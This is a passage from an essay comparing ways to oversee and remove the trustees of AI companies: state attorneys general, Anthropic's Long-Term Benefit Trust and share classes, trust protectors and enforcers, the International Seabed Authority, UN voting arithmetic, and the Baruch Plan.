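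The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not its charity law. Bonta could bring such a case against any business that endangered the public. A win could force OpenAI to change how it tests models while leaving every director in place. That might be a better remedy than removal if the directors are competent and the testing is the problem. Other states have also treated OpenAI mainly as a business. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The subpoena covered user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

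### What *Musk v. OpenAI* decided

While the officials were negotiating, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had donated about $38 million to it, tried to enforce the charity's purpose himself. He sued in August 2024, claiming that its leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning it into a profit-making business. Among other things, he asked the court to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, from the board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

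OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing because he was only a donor and most of his money had passed through intermediaries that took legal ownership of it. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both points in her January ruling, holding that a donor who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce its terms alongside the attorney general, even if the money went through an intermediary. A federal trial judge's reading of California law does not bind the state's courts. The ruling also helps only donors and a few others with a special interest, so it does not give people standing because they use ChatGPT or lost a job to it.

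Musk still lost. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late, and that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust, according to the Daily Journal, and the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

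The time limit matters less to an attorney general, who has ten years to bring a charity claim in California. Musk's motives were also easier to question than an official's usually are, because he owns a rival AI company. In April 2026, OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate him. It wrote that he had repeatedly tried "to wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain", in a letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Letting donors sue catches some breaches that officials miss, but it also gives wealthy competitors a way to attack an honest trustee.

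### Local voters and local jobs

California and Delaware together have about 40 million people, or half of one percent of humanity. Their attorneys general may have a legal duty to everyone OpenAI's charity serves, but only voters in their own states can re-elect them. Bonta's agreement reflects this local perspective, describing the charity's California assets as benefiting "the People of California". Senator Chris Coons of Delaware praised the deal for keeping a nonprofit "focusing on Americans' best interests" in control (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

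Bonta can often protect the world by protecting his own voters. An AI that escapes and attacks computers, for example, threatens Californians along with everyone else. But his voters' interests can differ from the rest of humanity's. If OpenAI's directors gave American customers cheap access to a medical AI and priced out most of Africa, they would arguably be neglecting humanity, but few California voters would demand their dismissal.

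Jobs and taxes give the officials another reason for leniency. The agreement with California opens by listing OpenAI's benefits to the state, including thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of economic benefit a year. Moving the headquarters requires the same 21 days' notice as changing the company's mission. The California Attorney General counted OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among the concessions he had won. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, said he was proud that OpenAI would still "call Delaware home" (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025).

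An older case shows how strong this pull can be. In 2002, the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company because nearly all the trust's money was in that one business. Pennsylvania's attorney general was supposed to protect the trust's beneficiaries, the poor children whose school it funds. But he was running for governor, and he went to court to block the sale, largely because it might hurt the town of Hershey and its workers. The trustees dropped the sale. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated from share prices that this had cost the trust about $850 million.

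Bonta's lawsuit is evidence against the most cynical version of this worry, because he sued one of his state's most valuable companies only a year after celebrating its decision to stay in the state. But asking a judge for penalties and better safeguards is less risky for the local economy than asking for the people in charge to be removed.

Staff are also scarce. An Urban Institute survey published in 2016 counted about 355 full-time employees working on charities across all the state offices that replied, in a country with more than a million charities. Money for outside experts can make up for part of this shortage. Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank for her review of OpenAI, and Bonta can bill the charity for some of his costs. Outside experts could still struggle to follow what hundreds of AI agents did over a weekend, especially if the company withheld the logs.

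An official can also do nothing, and the public then has little recourse. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition has asked Bonta to revisit his agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and to check whether the charity's board is independent enough. The coalition generally can't make him sue. Charity law also covers only charities, so an attorney general could use charity powers against Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust only if a court accepted that the trust was charitable.

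Despite these weaknesses, supporters of this approach can point out that no other candidate outside the companies has both an existing legal power over an AI trustee and a record of using that power to remove trustees. Jennings can open a case without waiting for anyone to sign a treaty or hold a lottery. If she wins, the judge's order is binding, and banks, auditors and company registrars will act on it. Either attorney general can also go to court without the other, so a company would have to win over both to be safe.

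The case for using attorneys general now is strong, at least against AI trustees that are charities, but the case for leaving the job to them permanently is weaker. Their record comes from overseeing charities that ran schools and owned land, where local officials understood the work and most of the people affected lived nearby. If the attorneys general decided to leave a bad AI trustee in office, a government in Nairobi or Jakarta could write to them but would have no right to bring the case itself.

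## The case for named guardians and self-renewing trustees

An attorney general answers to voters, and in the Hershey case those voters' interests badly hurt the trust's beneficiaries. Supporters of named guardians would instead give the removal power to a few people chosen in advance for their judgment, and make sure no one can reward or punish them. These guardians own no stock and face no election. They can read confidential documents, follow a technical dispute for years, and meet the same evening if something goes wrong.

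Many countries shield judges and central bankers in much the same way, because a good decision can be unpopular for a long time. Anthropic similarly argues that directors of an ordinary company have reason to favour stockholders, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Customers and suppliers can bargain over how the company treats them, but a stranger whom a dangerous AI model might harm has no contract with the company. Anthropic therefore gave people with no financial interest in the company a say over who sits on its board, mainly with extreme events in mind.

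Family trusts have had guardians like this for much longer, in the form of protectors.

### What a protector can do, and for whom

Suppose Ruth's deed names her friend Joan as protector. The drafter would probably let Joan dismiss and appoint trustees, and perhaps veto large payments or changes to the terms. Some deeds also let a protector add beneficiaries or move the trust to another country's law. Joan never holds the money. If the trustee, Carl, wants to lend it to his own business, she can refuse consent or replace him.

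Joan's freedom to decide depends on the kind of power Ruth gave her. If she holds it under a fiduciary duty, she must use it for the purpose Ruth had in mind, and a court can set aside a decision she made for another reason. She could not, for example, dismiss Carl for refusing to give her son a job. If the power is personal, she holds it for her own benefit and can largely use it as she likes. Ruth might give Amy a personal power to veto the sale of Amy's home, because Amy would be protecting her own interest.

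Deeds don't always make clear whether a power to choose trustees is fiduciary or personal, but courts usually treat it as fiduciary. In *Re Skeats' Settlement* (1889), an English judge refused to let the holders of such a power appoint one of themselves, because they owed the beneficiaries a disinterested choice. Delaware makes protectors fiduciaries by default, but lets the deed provide otherwise. That exception would be dangerous in a trust for humanity, because a protector with a personal power could dismiss an honest AI trustee to help a rival company she had invested in, and nobody could complain that she had misused the power.

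A protector can also act badly, so the deed may name someone who can dismiss her. Delaware law allows one protector to remove another. In the *Freiburg Trust* case of 2004, Jersey's Royal Court held that it had an inherent power to remove a protector, and used it, but somebody has to bring such a case. Ruth could avoid relying on a friend by naming herself, but if a settlor keeps too much power, a court may treat the property as still the settlor's own, as an English judge did with the Russian businessman Sergei Pugachev in 2017.

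### Why a purpose trust needs someone to enforce it

If Joan does nothing, Amy and Ben can still sue Carl, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could do the same. The English courts faced this problem in 1804 in *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, where a will left money for whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" the bishop approved. That phrase, which is about as broad as "the benefit of humanity", covered more than charity, so the attorney general could not enforce the gift. The judge, Sir William Grant, held that the trust failed because a court must have somebody in whose favour it can order the trustee to perform.

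Some jurisdictions have since allowed trusts for non-charitable purposes, as long as someone can enforce them in the attorney general's place. Under section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, for example, a trust for a declared purpose is valid if the purpose is possible to achieve. The trust's terms can name a person to enforce it, and if they don't, a court can appoint someone.

The Cayman Islands went further in 1997 with a law called the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime), or STAR. A STAR trust can serve people, purposes or both, but even a named beneficiary has no right to sue. Only an enforcer can sue, and the enforcer has the rights to information and to go to court that a beneficiary would normally have. Unless the deed shows a different intention, the enforcer has a fiduciary duty to see that the trustee carries out the trust properly. A trustee who finds that no suitable enforcer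 is willing to act must apply to the court for one within 30 days.

Under either law, the strength of a purpose trust depends on the person who enforces it. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, gave the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. They explained this choice on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

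These enforcers are better placed to challenge trustees who do too much than trustees who do too little. Stockholders would have a strong incentive to sue if the trustees installed directors who held back a profitable model for no good reason, but they might make money, at least for a while, if the trustees let the directors rush out an unsafe one. The company could sue instead, but it acts through its board, and the trustees choose most of the board. The Cayman default, an enforcer with a fiduciary duty to the trust's purpose, would serve humanity better.

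### Who can remove Anthropic's directors

The trust's own power is over the board. As of early October 2026, the board had seven seats, of which the trust filled four, common stockholders two, and investors with preferred stock one. The common stockholders' seats were held by Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. The trustees can dismiss the directors they elect, but not the other three.

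The trust can lose its majority when a seat is vacant. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in October. That left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders. The company's charter lets the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so on most questions his side could have outvoted the trust's directors for about five months. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

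Trustees have much less power over the company's daily operations. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Some press accounts say the trust can block major decisions, but Morley and his colleagues describe only a right to advance notice of some of those decisions. To oppose one, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to object, or replace those directors.

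Anthropic's charter required the company to give the trust only five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024 and reported the term in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. By comparison, California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice of a change of control at OpenAI.

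The five trustees can ask questions before anything has gone wrong, so they may learn more than an official who issues a subpoena afterwards. Their agreement with Anthropic lets them request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable effort or expense.

### Who can remove the trustees

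Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, as many hospital boards do. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, but they make the final choice.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which the lawyers present as a form of accountability because each trustee's colleagues must regularly decide whether to keep them. This makes it easy to remove a trustee who does the job badly, since nobody has to prove misconduct. But colleagues can also decline to reappoint a trustee for being too diligent. If a majority is enough, three trustees who wanted to avoid conflict could drop a fourth who kept asking awkward questions about safety tests.

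The lawyers' account describes no way for an outsider to dismiss a trustee during a term. A Delaware court could remove one for a serious breach, but mostly only the company and its long-standing stockholders have a clear right to ask it to.

The trustees have changed quickly. Of the first five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, left in December 2023, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano left the following April. Stein-Perlman complained in 2024 that the trust had replaced neither. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) but was no longer a trustee by late October.

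*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the three trustees who then served with Shah: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

None of the four made a career in AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they look like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Christiano, who has the technical background they lack, now sits on the board of OpenAI's charity. A group that picks its own members can change in this way without any outsider deciding that it should. But Bernanke was famous long before Anthropic existed and does not need the company's approval, and the design is supposed to select for that independence.

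### Who can change or end the trust

Under the 2023 design, the trustees and the stockholders could agree to significant changes to the trust. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the company's directors could also agree to such changes. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make them without the trustees' consent.

Stein-Perlman wrote about the last route in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). He argued that if stockholders can overrule, change or abolish the trust, Anthropic has not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders dislike. The trustees' power depends largely on how many votes this takes and who holds them, and Anthropic had published neither.

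In 2026, people who wrote about the trust often put the threshold at 85% of the votes, a figure from the charter that Stein-Perlman obtained. Under that charter, the threshold started at 75% and rose to 85% as the trust's power grew. In the earlier period, separate majorities of the founders' stock and the investors' preferred stock were also enough. A few large holders might have found that easier than winning three-quarters of all votes.

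The charter also required the approval of 75% of the directors. On a board of five, that meant four people, so three directors chosen by the trust could have blocked any change. Stein-Perlman thought this gave the trust a lot of protection against changes to the charter. But the trust's own founding document, the trust agreement, was still secret and might have contained a different rule.

This makes 85% a poor guide to how many votes it takes to end the trust today. loops read the charter that Anthropic amended in September 2026 and found no way for other stockholders to override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's special stock to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement.

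Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks the override is the best part of the design. He told Gioino that guardians will limit how far they push the company if they know investors can remove them. He and Idan Reiter studied the three companies that have given guardians of a social mission power over investors. The earliest was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

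In 2021 that board announced it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever stock by American state pension funds followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which was what they had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Sam Altman returned after his dismissal in 2023 and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

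Three companies are weak evidence for a general rule, and only one of them had an override of the kind Fried recommends. Still, in the other two, guardians could make a bold decision but could not make it last. Fried and Stein-Perlman largely agree about how the override works. Fried likes it because he fears trustees who damage the company for no gain, while Stein-Perlman worries about trustees who see a danger and back down. Fried concedes that nobody has yet tested Anthropic's version.

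### What the October 2026 filing changed

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing divides its stock into five classes, and two of these have only one share each.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
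| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |

The founders use their share to choose who fills the board seats that the trust does not control. If most of them can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The founders' share disappears if the number of founders still at the company stays below three for 90 days. After that, according to KSL, Anthropic's directors would serve three-year terms in three groups, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company for as long as they stay,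 and the trust to run it once enough of them have left.

According to Mowshowitz, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them. When Fried praised the override in June 2026, he could describe it as a check that investors held over the trustees. But once the founders have 50.1% of the general vote, investors cannot win a general vote against them, and only the founders and their staff have a realistic chance of overruling the trust.

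That would prevent a hedge fund that wanted faster product releases from buying up stock and dissolving the trust. Employees also know more about the company's safety work than most investors do, and many of them joined because of its mission. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees' voting stock disappears if they leave for a competitor. A rival therefore could not collect votes by hiring them.

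But the guardians are supposed to watch the people who run the company, and those people would now be half of the group that can overrule the guardians. The other half could easily side with the company's leaders. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed Altman against the board in 2023, when they could only threaten to leave. A similar revolt at Anthropic could also be backed by votes.

The filing also disclosed much that had been secret. Four days before it appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that the rules governing the trust were still undisclosed, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic then filed exhibits that included the trust and founder agreements. It had amended the filing by early November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and it can change the terms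 again before the sale.

Other records remain private. In October loops also asked for a voting agreement that appears to bind the trust and might limit whom it can choose as directors. Rijo mentions a stockholders' agreement among the 33 exhibits, but no document called a voting agreement. Such agreements usually end when a company lists its stock, but this one may have shaped the present board. The trust also has no duty to publish its minutes or votes, so the public cannot tell whether it has threatened to dismiss a director and got its way or has never considered doing so.

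### Guardians whom nobody outside chose

The obvious objection is that humanity had no part in choosing its guardians. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and they and their successors picked the rest after hearing the chief executive's views. All four trustees in October 2026 had built their careers at American institutions, though only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Unlike Andrea, who chose to give Bob her key in Pettit's example, humanity never gave Anthropic's trustees their power and has no way to revoke it.

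Defenders of the design would reply that it exists to keep outsiders from taking control. The outsiders most eager to choose an AI company's guardians are more likely to be investors who want a product sooner, rivals, and governments that want the technology for themselves than ordinary people. An open process for choosing guardians would give all of them a chance to influence the choice. Hawaii's experience supports this view, since outsiders, the state's justices, chose the Bishop Estate's trustees.

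I find no reason in the reply, however, to trust insiders.

The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but the people who can overrule them do. The seven founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg, which comes to roughly 10% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expects, those shares would be worth about $150 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens the financial motive but does not remove it.

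The founders could have kept unchecked control, since no law required them to create the trust. They have also never publicly tried to overrule it. This is some evidence of good faith, though Pettit would answer that the trustees' independence then depends on the founders' continued goodwill.

A trust can limit the influence of investors and politicians without giving insiders all the control. Its terms could reserve some trustee seats for people nominated by courts or scientific academies in several countries. They could also name an outside enforcer with a fiduciary duty to the trust's purpose and a right to see the trustees' records. Each nominating body would be another target for capture. The enforcer would be a less tempting target, because a government that captured the post could take the trustees to court but could not choose Anthropic's directors.

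## The case for an assembly of all states

Kenya's government has no say over who runs Anthropic or OpenAI. People who favour an assembly of all states see this as the basic fault in every arrangement run from a single country. They argue that whoever looks after something that belongs to everyone should answer to a body in which every state has a seat.

### The common heritage of mankind

The idea owes most to a debate about the deep seabed. In August 1967 Malta asked the United Nations General Assembly to declare the seabed "a common heritage of mankind". Malta's *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* (1967) proposed a treaty under which no state could claim the seabed, the profits would go mainly to poor countries, and an international agency would take charge of it "as a trustee for all countries".

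Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, explained why in a speech that November, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967). Engineers were learning to mine the ocean floor, and the law favoured whoever had the technology to get there first. Pardo feared that a few countries would use their lead to achieve "near-unbreakable world dominance". He wanted governments to consider international control before events became irreversible. This part of his argument would apply to advanced AI with little change.

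The comparison with the seabed is weaker on ownership. Nobody made the seabed, so states could declare it common property without taking it from anyone, whereas companies built their AI models with investors' money. A supporter can answer that Pardo's fear of domination applies regardless of who made the thing, but this justifies outside control of AI more than common ownership.

Small countries have the most to gain from an assembly of all states. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, who wrote the introduction to Pardo's *The Common Heritage* (1975), thought that weak nations benefit above all from cooperation under fair rules, because they cannot protect themselves by force. On legitimacy, Jim McLay, a New Zealand diplomat, argued that no other organization has the UN's universality. The farmer in Peru never agreed to a world referendum or an assembly of states, but her government would at least take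 part in the assembly.

Pardo did not want the General Assembly to run the seabed, so he proposed a separate agency. He told the committee that countries with the technology would hardly accept a body in which Malta had as many votes as the United States or the Soviet Union.

### How the International Seabed Authority works

The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, took decades to create. *The United Nations Law of the Sea Convention at Thirty* (Odunton, 2012) traces its history from Pardo's speech to the treaty of 1982, which came into force in 1994. Article 137 of the treaty gives all rights in the seabed's resources to mankind as a whole. The Authority acts on mankind's behalf, which makes it the trustee. It has about 170 members and three main parts.

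| Part | Who chooses it | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, which sets general policy | Each member state sends a representative and has one vote | Nobody |
| Council of 36 states, which approves and supervises mining contracts | The Assembly, for four-year terms | Nobody during a term, but the Assembly can elect other states afterwards |
| Secretariat, which runs the Authority from day to day | The Assembly elects its Secretary-General for four years, from candidates the Council proposes | The convention sets out no procedure for dismissing the Secretary-General during a term |

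A lawyer could argue that the power to elect a Secretary-General implies a power to dismiss one. The safer method is to wait for the next election, as the Assembly did in 2024 when it voted out the incumbent.

The Authority's power over mining companies may be a better model for AI, since it licenses their work under contract. It can suspend or end a company's rights for serious, persistent and wilful violations, but normally only after the company has had a chance to use its legal remedies, including a hearing before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Meanwhile, the Council can issue emergency orders to stop work that threatens serious harm to the sea. An AI agency with both powers could halt a dangerous training run at once and take longer to decide whether to revoke the developer's licence. Nobody knows how well this would work against a rich offender, because by 2025 the Authority had signed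 about 30 exploration contracts but had not authorized any commercial mining.

Article 160 of the 1982 convention calls the Assembly the "supreme organ" of the International Seabed Authority, but a later agreement limits its power. The United States and other industrial countries objected to the convention, partly because they expected poorer states to outvote them. To win them over, negotiators wrote the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS*, which prevails wherever it conflicts with the convention. The Assembly must now work from the Council's recommendations on budgets and on anything else the Council also handles. It can send a recommendation back but cannot substitute its own.

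The agreement also divides the Council into groups, including one of four large consumers of the minerals, one of four large investors in seabed mining and one of four large exporters. A majority of any group can block an important decision, which sometimes takes only three states. Despite these provisions, the United States has never joined. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law.

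Pardo's prediction was therefore about right. States with the technology insisted on more than an equal vote, and the most powerful of them stayed out anyway. An assembly meant to dismiss AI trustees would have the same problem, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

### What the UN General Assembly can and cannot do

Nearly every state is already a member of the UN General Assembly, so its supporters would not have to build a new institution. Each of its 193 members has one vote. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the states that vote yes or no, and "important questions" need two-thirds of them. The UN Charter's list of important questions includes expelling a member and approving the budget. The Assembly can add new categories by a simple majority, and could add the removal of an AI trustee.

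The UN General Assembly can make decisions that bind the UN. It sets the budget, decides what each member must pay, elects members of other UN bodies and creates new ones. In 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members it appoints. But it can generally only make recommendations to governments, and it has no authority over a company's directors. After it ended South Africa's mandate over what is now Namibia in 1966, South Africa continued to occupy the territory.

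States could give the Assembly more power through a treaty that creates an international AI agency and lets the Assembly elect and dismiss its head. Those decisions would bind the agency. Some proposals already give all members a role. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil under which the member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review a limit on the computing power used to train AI. That review would let them change the rules, but not choose who runs the laboratory.

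For emergencies there is a procedure called Uniting for Peace, which the Assembly adopted in 1950. It works like this:

1. The Security Council, the UN's 15-member body for peace and security, fails to act on a threat to peace because one of its five permanent members uses a veto.
2. Any nine members of the Council, or a majority of all UN members, ask for an emergency session of the Assembly. No state can veto this request.
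3. If the Assembly is not already meeting, it convenes within 24 hours.
4. It can then recommend collective measures, including armed force if someone has broken the peace.

In February 2022, eleven members of the Security Council used the Uniting for Peace procedure after Russia invaded Ukraine. Three days later, 141 states in the General Assembly voted to demand that Russia withdraw, five voted against and 35 abstained. Russia did not withdraw. The Assembly can act faster than a court or a citizens' assembly, but the procedure produces only a recommendation, which a trustee backed by a powerful government could also ignore.

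### The arithmetic of one state, one vote

If all 193 members vote, a two-thirds majority requires 129 votes. By the UN's population estimates for 2025, the 129 smallest members range from Tuvalu, with fewer than 10,000 people, to Chile, with about 20 million. Together they have about 720 million people, or 9% of humanity. These states could dismiss a trustee even if the governments representing nearly all of the other 91% objected.

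Protecting a trustee takes even fewer people. The 65 smallest members, with about 77 million people between them, or less than 1% of humanity, have enough votes to defeat the motion.

These are worst cases, because the 129 smallest members include Israel, Cuba, Belarus and the Netherlands, which rarely all vote the same way. In practice, though, the share of states that support a resolution can still differ widely from the share of the world's people they govern. The 2022 resolution on Ukraine passed easily, but the governments of more than half the world's people, including India and China, voted against it, abstained or stayed away.

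The obvious alternative is to give each state votes in proportion to its population.

| If every state votes | One state, one vote | Votes weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest share of people whose states can dismiss a trustee | 9% | 67% |
| Largest share of people who could be outvoted | 91% | 33% |
| Fewest states that can dismiss a trustee | 129 | About 17 |
| Fewest states that can block a dismissal | 65 | 2 (India and China) |

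If votes were weighted by population, only 36 states would gain voting share, because the average member has about 42 million people and most have fewer. India would gain most, going from 0.5% of the votes to 18%. The United States would rise to only 4%, so it seems unlikely to accept the change. India and China together would have 35%, enough to block any removal. China, which has several leading AI developers, could therefore protect one of them with only India's help.

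### Whether Assembly votes are for sale

Giving every state an equal vote also makes some votes cheap to buy. A trustee who wanted to stay in office could offer the governments of 65 poor or tiny states something each needed. At $100 million per state, this would cost $6.5 billion, less than half a percent of Anthropic's expected valuation.

There is good evidence that money affects how states vote. Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele compared the American aid that 143 countries received between 1973 and 2002 with how often each voted with the United States in the Assembly. They found that aid bought support, mainly through grants and money paid straight into a government's budget, which leaders can spend most freely.

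It is hard to tell whether American aid changes votes in the Assembly, because the United States may give more to governments that already agree with it. David Carter and Randall Stone tried to separate the two explanations. American law requires the State Department to list the Assembly votes it considers important, and democracies side with the United States on these more often than autocracies do. Carter and Stone used a statistical model of how governments respond to pressure over aid, and concluded that poor democracies agreed with Washington less than autocracies did but were more vulnerable to the pressure.

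China appears to reward votes too. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese spending abroad, reported that an African country that voted with China an extra 10% of the time could expect about 86% more official aid. That figure measures how aid follows votes, not how many votes a given sum would buy. Pressure sometimes fails. Charles Kegley and Steven Hook found no sign that the Reagan administration's policy of tying aid to votes had changed how recipients voted. In December 2017, Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that opposed his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The Assembly criticized the decision anyway, by 128 votes to nine, although 35 states abstained and 21 did not vote.

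None of this proves that someone could buy 65 votes on a single question. Most of the evidence is about average behaviour over many resolutions that had little practical effect. Removing the people who control an advanced AI would matter much more, so buyers would offer more and governments would have a stronger reason to refuse. The Assembly could also use a secret ballot, as it already does for elections. A bribed government could then take the money and vote as it liked, because the buyer couldn't check its vote, but its own citizens couldn't check either.

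### Governments that do not represent their people

Many of the governments in the Assembly have no good claim to speak for their people. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 6 billion people, 74% of the world's population, live in the autocracies. If people cannot dismiss their own president, it is odd to say that they are dismissing an AI trustee when the president's ambassador votes to remove it.

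This figure depends heavily on India. Our World in Data finds that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India accounts for 1.4 billion of that drop. India still holds competitive elections, and if it counted as a democracy, the share of people in autocracies would fall to about 56%. Another measure gives a similar result for states. *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground* (Richter, 2026) reports that Freedom House, an American research group, rates about 45% of countries as "Free".

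Weighting votes by population would count people more fairly, but it would strengthen this objection by giving more power to governments those people did not freely choose. Autocracies have roughly half of the votes when each state has one. If votes followed population, they would have about 74% by Nord and colleagues' count, enough to remove a trustee without any democracy's support.

Defenders of an assembly of all states argue that admitting only democracies would leave 6 billion people with no representative, even though an AI could harm them as much as anyone else. An unelected government also shares some interests with its people. Egypt's rulers may censor their critics, but they would probably object if an AI trustee charged more for a medical AI than Egyptian hospitals could afford, while a club of richer democracies might not.

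Someone would also have to decide which states count as democracies. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, only as an electoral one, and describe it as rapidly becoming more autocratic. A membership test would lead to a fight over every such judgment, and whoever won would control the assembly. This is a good argument against excluding states, but it gives people under a dictatorship no reason to accept their ruler's vote as their own.

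### A parliamentary assembly at the UN

Since 2007, an international campaign has proposed adding a parliamentary assembly to the UN. The General Assembly could create one as an advisory body without amending the Charter. National parliaments would at first send some of their own members, including opposition members, and voters might later elect representatives directly.

This would partly end each government's exclusive right to represent its country. In India, parties outside the governing coalition won more than 40% of the seats in the lower house in 2024, and some of their members could sit in the new body and vote against the government. The change would make much less difference for China or North Korea, whose legislatures have no real opposition to send.

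As a compromise between equal votes and votes by population, each country could also receive seats in proportion to the square root of its population. A country with 100 times as many people as another would then have ten times as many seats. India and China together would have about 9% of the seats, far too few to block a removal by themselves, and Tuvalu would no longer have as many seats as either of them.

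An advisory assembly could not dismiss a trustee unless states gave it that power by treaty. Six European countries gave an assembly a similar power when they created the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union. From 1952, the Community's Common Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, could by a two-thirds vote force the whole executive to resign. All six were democracies, and each had agreed in advance to accept the result.

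## The case for a small council of states with vetoes

Advocates of a small council would give the removal power to the few states that could enforce a dismissal, because a powerful government can ignore the General Assembly. An order to replace the head of an AI laboratory does nothing unless somebody can enter the building and arrest people who disobey. For most of the leading developers, only the American or Chinese government can do that. Neither is likely to join a body that could hand control of its AI industry to a rival, so each would insist on a veto.

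The founders of the United Nations accepted the same bargain in 1945. When smaller states objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft charter in front of them to show that there would be no charter without it.

The five states with vetoes on the Security Council govern only about a quarter of the world's people, so this arrangement does badly on legitimacy. Its supporters care more about enforcement, and can argue that the farmer in Peru is better off with a council that can remove a dangerous trustee, even an unrepresentative one, than with a representative assembly that lacks that power.

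### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal

A year after San Francisco, the United States asked the other great powers to give up part of their veto. On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives. It would have been a trustee much like the international AI bodies people now propose.

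Baruch wanted fixed penalties for five offences, including illegal possession of a bomb and interference with the Authority's work. Under the UN Charter, all five great powers had to agree before the UN could punish anyone. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic weapons: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His main reason was speed, since he thought a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

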